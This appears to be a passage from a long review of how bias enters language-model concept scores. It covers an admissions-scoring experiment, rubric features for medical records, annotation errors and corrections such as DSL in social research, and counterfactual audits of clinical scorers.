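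The cause matters because unbiased labels would not have fixed a tool that lacked the relevant features. Amazon first tried to make the tool treat terms related to women as neutral, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon abandoned it by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

### Three ways to remove gender

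Orthogonalisation removes information about gender from the embeddings, for example by deleting the direction that separates men from women. If this works completely, any selection rule that uses the embeddings will satisfy demographic parity. Isley and colleagues object that this is unfair when one group is better qualified. If women make up half of the applicants but deserve 60% of the places, orthogonalisation would still give them 50%. Orthogonalisation might also count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

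They rejected orthogonalisation on these theoretical grounds without testing it. The argument is strongest when the method removes all information about gender. In practice, it may remove only some, which would move the admitted share only part of the way toward the applicants' share.

Redaction removes signs of gender from the application before the embedding model processes it. For instance, the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and deleted names. The male and female versions become the same text, so bias_T is zero for any model that uses the redacted text.

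A model could still predict the applicants' gender from the redacted embeddings with an AUC of 81.2%, down from 99.6% before redaction. Isley and colleagues attribute this to subtle patterns in the text, but some of the remaining clues may be obvious, because the researchers instructed the language model to leave in interests and professions such as ballet, nursing and engineering. Deleting those too would remove much of what an admissions officer needs to know.

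Label bias can therefore still affect scores in a way the correspondence experiment would not detect. With b = 1, a woman whose redacted application has π = 0.3 would lose 0.4 points, and a man whose redacted application has π = 0.7 would gain 0.4.

Marginalisation scores both versions of every application and takes a weighted average:

h_T(x) = w × h(T(x, m)) + (1 − w) × h(T(x, f))

An applicant gets the same score whichever gender the application originally showed, so bias_T is again zero. But marginalisation also removes gender when gender is a proxy for a missing qualification. In the public service example, equal weights would give every applicant 12.9 points, lowering women's average score from 13.2 and raising men's from 12.6, even though the original scores were fair.

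Isley and colleagues report that marginalisation generally did better than the other embedding-based methods, but it selected substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the named features did.

### A rubric of 396 features

One can build a representation that contains only relevant facts, instead of removing gender from an embedding. Isley and colleagues call theirs a rubric embedding. They decided what to include by studying the programme's evaluation guidelines, watching officers evaluate applications and taking part in committee discussions.

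| Part of the application | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 335 | Majors, honours, grades in particular courses, rank of previous university |
| Letters of recommendation | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned, suitability of the recommender |
| Essays | 14 | Grammar, clarity, how well the essay follows the prompt |
| Résumé | 8 | Years in each sector, seniority, career path |

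GPT-5 models assigned the concept scores, and people reviewed cases where the models' assessments differed from human ones. The study of standardised tests, which used the same number of features, describes the process in detail. For transcripts, the models copied courses and grades into a fixed format and converted foreign grades to the American 4.0 scale, using official conversion tables where they could. Ordinary software then calculated the averages. Scoring letters and essays required judgement, but the instructions gave concrete criteria, such as the number and severity of grammatical errors.

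Most of the 396 features are therefore facts a person can look up. A scorer's prejudice can affect a rating for "voice and originality" more easily than it can affect a microeconomics grade.

The researchers compared models that used the rubric, the original embeddings, the redacted embeddings, marginalisation, and a combination of the rubric with the original embeddings. The rubric model's bias_T stayed close to zero at every value of b. It also selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest average true score. Its class was still the strongest when the researchers measured quality by previous grades or by scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Previous grades are the weaker check because the rubric includes them.

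### Why more information made the predictions worse

The combined model had all the information in the rubric and more. It predicted the biased scores better than the rubric model did, but it predicted the officers' original scores worse.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, had already worked out when this happens. Let Y be the truth and Y′ the biased label. A simple model S predicts Y′ from features X, and a full model F predicts it from X and extra features Z. If both models make the best possible predictions of Y′, their average squared errors on the truth differ by

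E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 × E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The part in brackets is how much of the remaining variation in the biased label the extra features explain, and it can't be negative. The last part measures whether, among people with the same X, the full model gives higher predictions to those who truly deserve them. If it doesn't, the extra features can't improve predictions of the truth and will usually make them worse.

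For example, a man and a woman have identical rubric features and both deserve 14 points. With b = 1, and ignoring random variation, the man's biased score is 15 and the woman's is 13.

| | Prediction for the man | Prediction for the woman | Average squared error on the biased scores | Average squared error on the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric and embeddings | 15 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

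The embeddings reveal which applicant is the man, and this information helps only to predict the bias. The example assumes that officers base their scores only on information in the rubric, which Isley and colleagues argue was nearly true of their programme.

Extra information can also make a model's predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But because police there make more arrests for the same behaviour, the person has probably committed fewer offences and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend in future. Adding neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

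More information generally helps when labels differ from the truth only by random error. But developers usually have only the labels, so they can't tell whether the error is random. A university that compared the models on its past scores would choose the combined one, because it predicts those scores best.

### Limits of the experiment

#### Synthetic bias and assumed truth

The added bias depended only on gender. Real reviewers might instead penalise career breaks, or doubt women's mathematical ability while trusting their essays. Their bias would then depend on the application's contents, and the first formula would no longer hold exactly. A rubric might also offer less protection, because if it recorded career breaks and reviewers unfairly marked them down, the model would learn the penalty directly.

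The experiment can't detect bias already in the officers' scores because it counts those scores as correct. The same officers helped design the rubric, which gives the rubric an advantage in predicting their judgements. Predicting an outcome that doesn't depend on the officers would be a better test.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They used applications from nine earlier rounds to predict students' first-semester grades in economics and statistics. Without GRE scores, a model that used past grades and information about applicants' universities explained 18% of the variation. Adding detailed features from the application materials raised this to 24%. The features therefore measure something besides officers' opinions. But only 2,159 of the 13,092 applicants had enrolled, so they had to estimate grades for everyone else. Grades in two courses also don't measure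 leadership or public service.

#### What the gender swap leaves unchanged

The swap did not change the transcripts, because the standardised text contained no names or direct references to gender. So 335 of the 396 features could not have changed, and the near-zero bias_T is evidence only about the scoring of the other 61.

Transcripts can still contain clues to gender. In the study of standardised tests, the features included 44 variables from a US government survey of universities, which collects demographic information about students. If the admissions rubric included the share of women at a university, graduates of women's colleges would stand out, and the swap would not change that feature.

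The swap also left the substance of the letters unchanged. If professors write weaker recommendations for equally good women, changing "she" to "he" will not make a letter stronger, and both versions will rate as weak endorsements on the rubric.

#### Biased weights on legitimate features

The public service example also shows how far label bias can distort the weight on a legitimate feature. A fair model gives public service a weight of 2 points. With b = 1, every man's label rises by one point and every woman's falls by one. Two thirds of the applicants with public service are women, so the average label in that group falls by 0.33. Most applicants without it are men, so their average label rises by 0.27.

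A model whose only input is whether an applicant has public service experience will therefore learn a weight of 2 − 0.33 − 0.27, or about 1.4 points. Women's average advantage falls from 0.60 points to 0.42, which a correspondence experiment would not detect.

Still, women lose only 0.18 points on average, even though the labels moved by two points against them. For a linear model that fits its training data as closely as possible, the average loss is

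2b × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in gender that the features explain together. Public service alone explains about 9%, and 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. If hundreds of features together explained 40%, women would lose 0.8 points at b = 1.

Isley and colleagues don't report how well their 396 features predict gender, which makes the experiment harder to judge. They report that the share of women in the rubric model's class stayed stable even when b was large, which suggests that the loss was small in this programme. It could be larger in another programme, especially one whose men and women have very different academic backgrounds.

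### Rubrics for health records

In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to make 15 kinds of medical prediction, such as readmission, a new diagnosis of lupus, or a low sodium level, from the records of 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. The study tested accuracy, not fairness, but it shows what would have to change before the admissions result could apply in a hospital.

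The language model GPT-5 mini wrote a separate rubric for each prediction task after reading the records of about 40 patients, half of whom had the outcome. It then used the rubric to reorganise each patient's record under fixed headings. With all the training data, models based on these rubrics reached an average AUC of 76.3%, compared with 69.9% for the same method without a rubric. A specialised medical model pretrained on 2.57 million patients reached 72.5%.

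In the main version, an embedding model turned the completed rubric into numbers with no stated meaning, so a doctor could read the text but not interpret the weights. Isley and colleagues' method is closer to another version, in which a program converted the rubric into named features, between 147 and 450 for each prediction. This version did poorly with few training patients, nearly caught up when trained on all the data, and was the most accurate of all at predicting laboratory results. When it predicted low sodium, the largest weights were on earlier sodium measurements, as a doctor would expect.

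Readable features can still cause fairness problems here. The program added a feature for nearly every item to record whether the information was missing. A missing blood test can reflect poor access to care rather than good health. The rubrics also included sex, and one example patient summary gave ethnicity. The admissions rubric left out all such information, but in medicine sex and ethnicity can be relevant to a patient's risk.

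Biased labels can also affect which features end up in the rubric. GPT-5 mini wrote it by looking for features that separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. If doctors miss lupus more often in one group, some of those patients will be labeled as healthy, and the rubric may include features that predict who gets a diagnosis instead of who is ill. Demirel and colleagues also had the model write rubrics from a description of the task, without any patient data, and the average AUC fell only from 76.3% to 75.1%. When the labels are suspect, that small drop seems acceptable in exchange for features chosen without them, though the labels would still determine the weights.

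With ten training patients per outcome, written summaries that included GPT-5 mini's interpretation of the evidence reached an AUC of 70.1%, compared with 64.9% for the standard rubrics. Removing the interpretation lowered the AUC to 68.7%. The model's medical knowledge is useful when data are scarce, but its interpretations could carry inherited bias into the prediction. The admissions rubric limits this risk by recording mostly facts.

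Copying the admissions method is hardest to justify for predictions such as a low sodium level, because a laboratory measures the outcome directly. It is easier to justify for diagnoses and for decisions such as a transfer to intensive care, which depend on human judgement. Even for these, a hospital would need more data than this study had to check the result for each group. The lupus test, for example, included only 20 patients who went on to receive the diagnosis. Demirel and colleagues call for expert review and separate evaluation of patient groups before anyone uses such models in a clinic.

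Researchers could repeat the admissions experiment in medicine without inventing the bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a dataset that records both what patients' care cost and how much care they needed. With cost as the label, researchers could train one model on a rubric written by clinicians and another on black-box embeddings of the same records, then compare how well each identifies the Black and white patients with the greatest need.

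## Using concept scores as data in social research

Social researchers who use concept scores as data typically have a language model label each text, for example by marking whether a social media post contains hate speech. They then use regression to test whether the share of marked posts varies with the author's gender, education or party. If the model makes more mistakes about one group, this can produce a false finding.

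### How a scoring error becomes a finding

In this invented example, a researcher compares how often two groups express anger in their posts. Each group expresses anger in 20% of its posts. The scorer catches 90% of the angry posts in each group, but it also marks 5% of group A's calm posts and 15% of group B's as angry.

| Share of all posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry and marked as angry | 0.90 × 20% = 18% | 0.90 × 20% = 18% |
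| Calm but marked as angry | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.15 × 80% = 12% |
| Measured rate of anger | 22% | 30% |
| True rate of anger | 20% | 20% |

Although the scorer is 90% accurate overall, the researcher would report an eight-point gap that doesn't exist. With 10,000 posts from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6.8 to 9.2 points.

The same scorer can hide a real difference between groups. If 29.4% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's were angry, the scorer would measure a rate of 30% for both.

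If the false-positive rate were 15% in both groups, the scorer could not create a gap where none existed. It would shrink a real gap of 10 points to 7.5, which is a less serious problem.

### Do scoring errors differ between groups?

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on texts with the same content written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. On 20 short messages, all 19 models marked the AAVE version as angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 marked it as toxic more often, by 9 points. These gaps are about as large as the one in the invented example.

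Names had a much smaller effect. When Törnberg changed only the name in 211 short biographies, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the gap averaged 1.2 points and was significant for only one model. Bias is therefore a greater concern when researchers score people's own writing than when they score standardised descriptions of them.

Törnberg created the AAVE texts by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps could differ in natural writing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared emotion models with human labels and found a similar pattern. The best models produced more false positives for anger and disgust in AAVE texts. GPT-4o mini and a related model also missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in AAVE as in General American English. A study using these scores could report that AAVE speakers are angrier and less joyful than they are.

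Checking a few labels by hand may not reveal the problem. If the researcher in the example read 50 posts from each group, about 40 in each would be calm. The scorer would have marked about two of group A's calm posts and six of group B's as angry, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting the scores with human labels

A larger random sample can correct the gap. Suppose trained coders read 500 randomly chosen posts from each group. In a typical sample, they find anger in 20% of each group's posts, while the scorer finds it in 22% of group A's and 30% of group B's. Subtracting these errors of 2 and 10 points from the measured rates gives 20% for both groups. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods from 2023, builds on this idea.

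Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It has four steps:

1. Choose posts for the coders at random, with a known probability π for each post (here 500 / 10,000 = 0.05), and split all the posts into several parts.
2. For each part, use the coded posts in the other parts to train a model that predicts the human label from the machine label and the author's group. Call its prediction g.
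3. Give every post a corrected value, Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g). Y is the human label (1 for angry, 0 for calm), and R is 1 if a coder read the post and 0 otherwise.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values instead of the machine labels.

Of every 30 group B posts that the scorer marks as angry, 18 really are, so g should be about 0.60 for these posts. An unread post keeps that value. A post that a coder read gets 0.60 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.6 if it is angry and 0.60 − 20 × 0.60 = −11.4 if it is calm. These two values make no sense for a single post because each coded post represents 20 posts, but the average over all the posts, read and unread, is 0.60.

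The average is right even if the model in step 2 is bad. If the model predicted 0.90 instead, unread posts would get 0.90, and coded posts would get 2.9 or −17.1. The average would still be 0.60 because the coded posts cancel out the model's error, which is why DSL works even with a heavily biased scorer.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies on the smaller human sample. For the invented example, typical results would be:

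| Method | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 20,000 posts | 8 points | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Human labels alone, 1,000 posts | 0 points | −5.0 to 5.0 |
| Subtracting each group's average error | 0 points | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| DSL | 0 points | −3.4 to 3.4 |

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on real datasets, including one where a language model detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Confidence intervals for the share of misinformation contained the true value only 0.6% of the time with machine labels alone, but 96.2% of the time with DSL and 100 human labels. DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, DSL's error was 4.9 points, barely better than the 5.0 for human labels alone, because DSL can correct for inaccurate labels but can't make them more informative.

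DSL requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human coding. Researchers can oversample a small group, but they can't let coders pick the texts that look interesting. The full collection must also be available at the start.

Some researchers discard labels for which the model reports low confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that errors in the reported confidence can materially change regression results. A better approach is to keep the probability the model gives each answer and combine these probabilities with human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can make the corrected estimates more precise than using only the model's top answer.

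#### When the coders are biased too

All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them the author's likely dialect. This suggests that without this information, they misread some of the AAVE tweets.

If the coders in the example wrongly marked 5% of group B's calm posts as angry and made no other mistakes, they would find anger in 24% of that group's posts. The correction would then leave a false gap of four points, no matter how many posts they read. Coders who know the dialect would help more than a larger sample.

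### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran the regression for each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one of the two results was statistically significant, or if both were significant in opposite directions.

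The error rate was about 50% for the smallest models and 31% for the best ones. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%.

This way of counting exaggerates the problem somewhat. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with machine labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained common far from it, and small differences around the threshold can't explain a reversed result.

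On one task, some labels were highly accurate, with an F1 score of 93%, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

A dishonest researcher could also choose the model and prompt that give the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Luck alone would produce many of these, because 18 models and at least five prompts allow 90 or more attempts per hypothesis. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

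Even an honest researcher has to choose a prompt, and the choice can change the result. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a Mistral model to label texts about abortion. Depending on the prompt, the model classified between 37.1% and 53.9% of the texts as opposing abortion, compared with 67.5% in the human labels. Comparing several prompts would have shown that the estimate was unstable, but not that every estimate was too low.

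Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data, is the usual defence against picking favourable results. It works poorly here because a researcher can privately test an existing model before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will use a model that is not yet available.

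Baumann and colleagues also tested DSL and a similar method. Both reduced false positives to the intended level but missed real differences more often than the uncorrected analysis, by up to 60 percentage points. The table above shows why, since DSL's interval is almost three times as wide as the scorer's. A study of that size would usually miss a real gap of two points. The uncorrected analysis seems more powerful only because it doesn't account for the scorer's mistakes.

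### Do models side with particular groups of annotators?

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) had more reassuring results. Three models labelled texts for toxicity (in two datasets), offensiveness and politeness, and their labels did not consistently agree more with human annotators of a particular gender, race or education level. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement were between 0.46 and 0.55. How much the annotators disagreed with each other mattered far more than their gender, race or education.

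This doesn't contradict Baumann and colleagues or Törnberg, because Brown and colleagues compared groups of annotators, not groups of authors. If men and women both labeled every post in the invented example correctly, the scorer would agree with each group 90% of the time, but its scores would still show eight points more anger in group B's posts. Small average differences in agreement can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of text, and those are the errors that change a regression's results.

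A newer study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), did find that the models it tested matched white and college-educated annotators best. It compared 23 open models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and tweet intimacy with the full spread of ratings in each demographic group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models trained to follow instructions scored on average 0.047 higher for white than for Black annotators.

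The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both used offensiveness and politeness data from the same collection, and both found more agreement with white annotators in that data. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test the toxicity data, in which the lean went the other way. The lean therefore seems to depend on the task, and Brown and colleagues go too far when they say that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern.

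A model can also be wrong about every group without favouring one. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) measured disagreement about offensiveness by estimating the average rating for each age group. When they used GPT-5.2 without example ratings, the confidence intervals contained the group's actual average only 11.7% of the time. Prediction-powered inference raised this to 95%.

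They then directed more of the human labeling to groups the model predicted poorly. This reduced the error for people over 50 from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0.

Asking the model to answer as a member of the group is cheaper but unreliable. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test, this approach produced correct intervals only 13.3% of the time. Occhipinti and colleagues found that it moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. Demographic categories may reveal too little about a person. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found that these categories explained only about 8% of the variation in how people labeled tweets for sexism.

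### Discovering concepts nobody listed

In all of these studies, the researcher knew which concept to measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the headlines' embeddings, which gives each headline a single vector of latents. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selects the latents that best predict clicks, and a language model describes each selected latent in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

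Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts clicks. On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered those answers with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than rival methods. Movva and colleagues also report new findings about how Republicans' and Democrats' language differs in speeches to Congress.

Some of the concepts the method finds may reflect what the texts are about. If one party speaks more about farming, "mentions crops" will predict party even if both parties talk about farming in the same way. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for policy area or another known factor when selecting latents.

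A researcher should still check each hypothesis on new headlines. If a language model scores those headlines, the scores can contain the same group-dependent errors as any other scores.

### Testing thousands of concepts

Testing thousands of concepts at once can produce many false discoveries. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of an experiment in which some participants receive information about a policy and all participants then write about the policy. A sparse autoencoder measures 10,000 concepts in their answers, and the information affects 100 of them. If the researcher tests every concept at the 5% significance level and detects all 100 real effects, about 5% of the other 9,900 concepts will also appear significant. That adds about 495 false discoveries, which make up 83% of the 595 significant results.

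The strictest common remedy divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each concept then needs a p-value below 0.000005, which few real effects can reach in an experiment with a few hundred people. Carlson instead limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. With k = 10 and a 5% limit, at least 95% of such studies would have nine or fewer false discoveries. A list of 80 concepts would then usually include at least 71 with real effects.

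Carlson's method has four steps. First, a sparse autoencoder trained by someone else marks each concept as present or absent in each text. Second, the researcher chooses what to test for every concept, such as the difference between the two halves of the experiment. Third, the method sets a cutoff for significance. In the simplest version, it simulates the tenth-largest difference that would occur if no concept really differed, and sets the cutoff at a value that this difference would exceed only 5% of the time. The simulation preserves the relationships between concepts, which matters because many concepts overlap. Fourth, a language model describes the concepts that passed, and the researcher tests the descriptions on texts that the model was not given when it wrote them.

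Unlike HypotheSAEs, the method doesn't first narrow the list to concepts that predict an outcome. Carlson argues that such filtering can discard real effects and gives researchers another choice they could exploit. Using an existing sparse autoencoder makes it practical to study a few hundred texts. A dishonest researcher could still try several autoencoders and report only the best result. Carlson thinks this is unlikely to work because different autoencoders tend to learn similar features, but some studies have found low overlap between training runs, which makes that less certain.

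A correction for multiple tests protects against chance findings but not against a biased scorer. In the invented example, the false gap of eight points is about 13 times its standard error. The strictest correction for 10,000 tests requires a gap of about 4.6 standard errors, so the false finding would easily pass. A researcher who compares groups therefore also needs human labels for the concepts on the final list.

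### Why good predictors can be poor instruments

Plisiecki argues that developers mostly judge embeddings by how well they predict or retrieve things, while a scientific instrument has to meet other standards. Its results should be consistent across samples, traceable to particular words, and based on meaning rather than surface features. To test the last requirement, Plisiecki suggests comparing surface similarity with similarity in meaning. "The patient refused treatment" and "the patient refused treatment!" should have nearly the same representation. "The patient resumed treatment" looks similar but means something else, so its representation should be further away.

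By these standards, Plisiecki finds older word embeddings attractive for measurement. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector. They are less sensitive to capitals and punctuation, and a researcher can inspect the words closest to any result. But they combine all of a word's senses, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound would share a vector. Plisiecki's paper proposes standards but doesn't test which kind of embedding measures better in practice. For clinical notes, losing a word's context could easily do more harm than sensitivity to punctuation.

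Named concept scores make it easier to trace a result to the text, but they can still vary with surface features they should ignore, as the anger scores did in Törnberg's dialect experiment.

The same concept name can also be defined in different ways, which affects construct validity. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate news articles for "gender bias" from 1 to 6, using one of three definitions. One focused on how visible each gender was, another on stereotyped traits, and the third on irrelevant mentions of gender. The choice of definition changed people's average rating by up to 0.34 points and GPT-4o's by 0.96. Llama 3.1 8B's changed by only 0.06, so models aren't always more sensitive to the definition than people are. Two studies that report "gender bias" scores may therefore have measured different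 things, so studies should publish the full definition along with the model and prompt.

### Bias in society or bias in the scorer?

A gap between groups in concept scores has two parts:

measured gap = real gap in the texts + gap caused by scoring errors

In the invented example, this is 8 = 0 + 8. An auditor can measure the scoring errors by running a correspondence experiment on the scorer, as Törnberg did, because the experiment makes the real gap zero. A social researcher who wants to measure the real gap has to estimate the scoring errors and subtract them.

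Researchers studying history sometimes deliberately use a model's biased associations. For example, they might train word embeddings only on books from the 1910s so that the embeddings capture the stereotypes in those books. If they ask a current chatbot to score the same books instead, its answers may also reflect stereotypes from recent text. Changes in its scores over time could also partly reflect differences in how well it interprets the language of each decade.

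Even a correct measurement of the texts may not describe the people in them. Suppose careful readers agree that hospital notes call patients from one group "difficult" more often. The patients may have behaved differently, or the doctors may have judged the same behaviour more harshly. Human labels can rule out the scorer as the cause, but researchers would need evidence from outside the notes, such as recordings of the appointments, to distinguish between these two explanations.

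## Where bias survives readable features

A system can treat groups unfairly even when every feature has a readable name. The list of concepts may leave out something that matters mainly to one group, or the scorer may give different scores on the same question depending on which group the patient seems to belong to. Even accurate scores can reveal a patient's race. An auditor has to test for these problems separately, because a system can have one without the others.

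### Gaps in the concept list

A list of concepts tends to suit the patients its writers had in mind. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, studied 754 hospital notes, 366 of them about gender-expansive patients, a group that includes transgender people. They measured stigmatising language with and without misgendering (referring to a patient as the wrong gender). The two measures should be nearly the same for other patients. An auditor whose list had no question about misgendering would miss a kind of stigma that mostly affects gender-expansive patients, and would underestimate the gap between them and other patients.

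A missing concept can also change what the remaining ones mean. Suppose many patients miss appointments because they have no transport, but the list has no question about transport. The regression will give "missed appointments" some of the weight that belongs to transport, and a reader may conclude that carelessness leads to readmission. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, warn that a model with missing concepts can mislead its users about which concepts matter. They also point out that nobody can list everything relevant to readmission. Even "smoking status" has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit.

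To solve this, their program repeatedly revises the list. It drops one concept, asks a language model for replacements based on part of the data, and uses the rest of the data to decide whether to accept one. They proved that with enough data the program settles on the most predictive concepts, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. This offers some protection against stereotypes, because a stereotyped concept that predicts nothing will eventually drop out, but it doesn't protect against stereotypes that biased labels make predictive.

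Feng and colleagues also mention that the program can hide the outcome from the language model by asking for a concept that predicts "some label Y" instead of readmission. An auditor could generate the list both ways and compare the results. Concepts that appear only when the prompt names the outcome probably come more from the model's prior associations than from the notes, so they are the first to check for stereotypes.

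To look for omissions, an auditor can adapt a definition from research on concept bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats a list as complete when

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that once we know the concept scores C, the text X adds almost no information about the outcome Y. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists rarely meet this standard. A bias audit also needs to check whether they fall short by the same amount for every group.

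The auditor can estimate this by fitting one readmission model to the concept scores and another to the scores plus a black-box embedding of the note. Suppose the embedding raises the AUC from 0.74 to 0.75 for group A and from 0.66 to 0.74 for group B. This would suggest that the concept list captures nearly everything useful in group A's notes but misses a lot in group B's. The auditor can then read the group B notes on which the two models disagree most. The embedding may only be helping to predict label bias, as it did in the admissions experiment, so the larger gain for group B doesn't prove that the list omits something.

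### The same question with a different answer

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 discharge notes and makes two versions of each, which differ only in the signs of the patient's race. The scorer answers yes to "Is the patient non-compliant?" for 12% of the notes in one version and 17% in the other. If the second model gives this concept a weight of 0.5, the average score shifts by

0.5 × (0.17 − 0.12) = 0.025

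Most patients' scores don't change at all, but a change in answer from no to yes shifts a patient's score by 0.5. Because the average shift of 0.025 makes this look negligible, the auditor should report how many patients' answers change from no to yes.

Some answers would change after any edit to the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is weak evidence that the model responds to gender. They also reanalysed a published evaluation that had found clinical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Once they compared each effect with the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

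An audit of the scorer should therefore include a third version of each note, with a harmless paraphrase in place of the group signal. Yang and colleagues match the size of the two edits by having a language model change about the same share of the text. This control is stricter than the repeated prompts Young and Matthews used because it also accounts for sensitivity to wording.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In the example, the group signal might change 60 answers from no to yes and 10 from yes to no, while a paraphrase might change 35 each way. Both edits would have the same flip rate, but only the group signal would make patients look less compliant. Yang and colleagues recommend estimating the direction with a regression, and they found clear gender bias this way in a task where a model guesses people's occupations from their biographies. They also recommend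 comparing the model's probabilities where possible, because these, like logits, reveal shifts too small to change an answer.

#### Evidence from clinical notes

Evidence on clinical scorers is limited. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* tested models that find mentions of social circumstances in patients' records. When the researchers added descriptions of race and gender to sentences, both ChatGPT and their own fine-tuned models changed some answers, though the fine-tuned models changed significantly fewer. Descriptions of patients as Black were the most likely to change an answer about adverse circumstances, but the differences between groups were not significant, possibly because the test was small.

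A larger scorer may be more consistent across patient groups. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3 70B was about equally accurate for all the groups tested, while a much smaller Llama model had an F1 score of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients. Some groups were very small, though, and a second dataset had only one Asian and two Black participants.

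Hospitals' privacy rules can prevent auditors from comparing accuracy across groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not make this comparison because the hospital's data controllers did not allow notes to be linked to patient identifiers. Swapping group signals avoids this problem because the auditor assigns the groups and doesn't need to know anyone's real race.

The swaps themselves need checking. *DeVisE* (2025) describes a dataset of 166,731 altered hospital notes, each with one change to the patient's age, gender, ethnicity or a vital sign. Its creators used a file-comparison tool to confirm that nothing else in each note had changed, and reviewed the results by hand. They found no errors in the demographic changes.

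#### Names and dialect

Törnberg's experiments with names and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) also covered self-discipline, a concept close to non-compliance. When only the name changed, 18 of 19 models were less likely to call a person self-disciplined if the name was typically Black. The gap averaged 6 percentage points, about the same as in the invented example, and was significant for seven models.

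The same models were slightly more likely to call people with Black names hireable. An auditor who tested only that question would conclude that the models favoured Black applicants. But when Törnberg signalled race through dialect instead, the models called AAVE writers hireable 31 points less often than writers of matched texts in standard English, and judged their texts professional in tone 77 points less often. An audit therefore has to test each concept with each kind of signal that occurs in the real documents.

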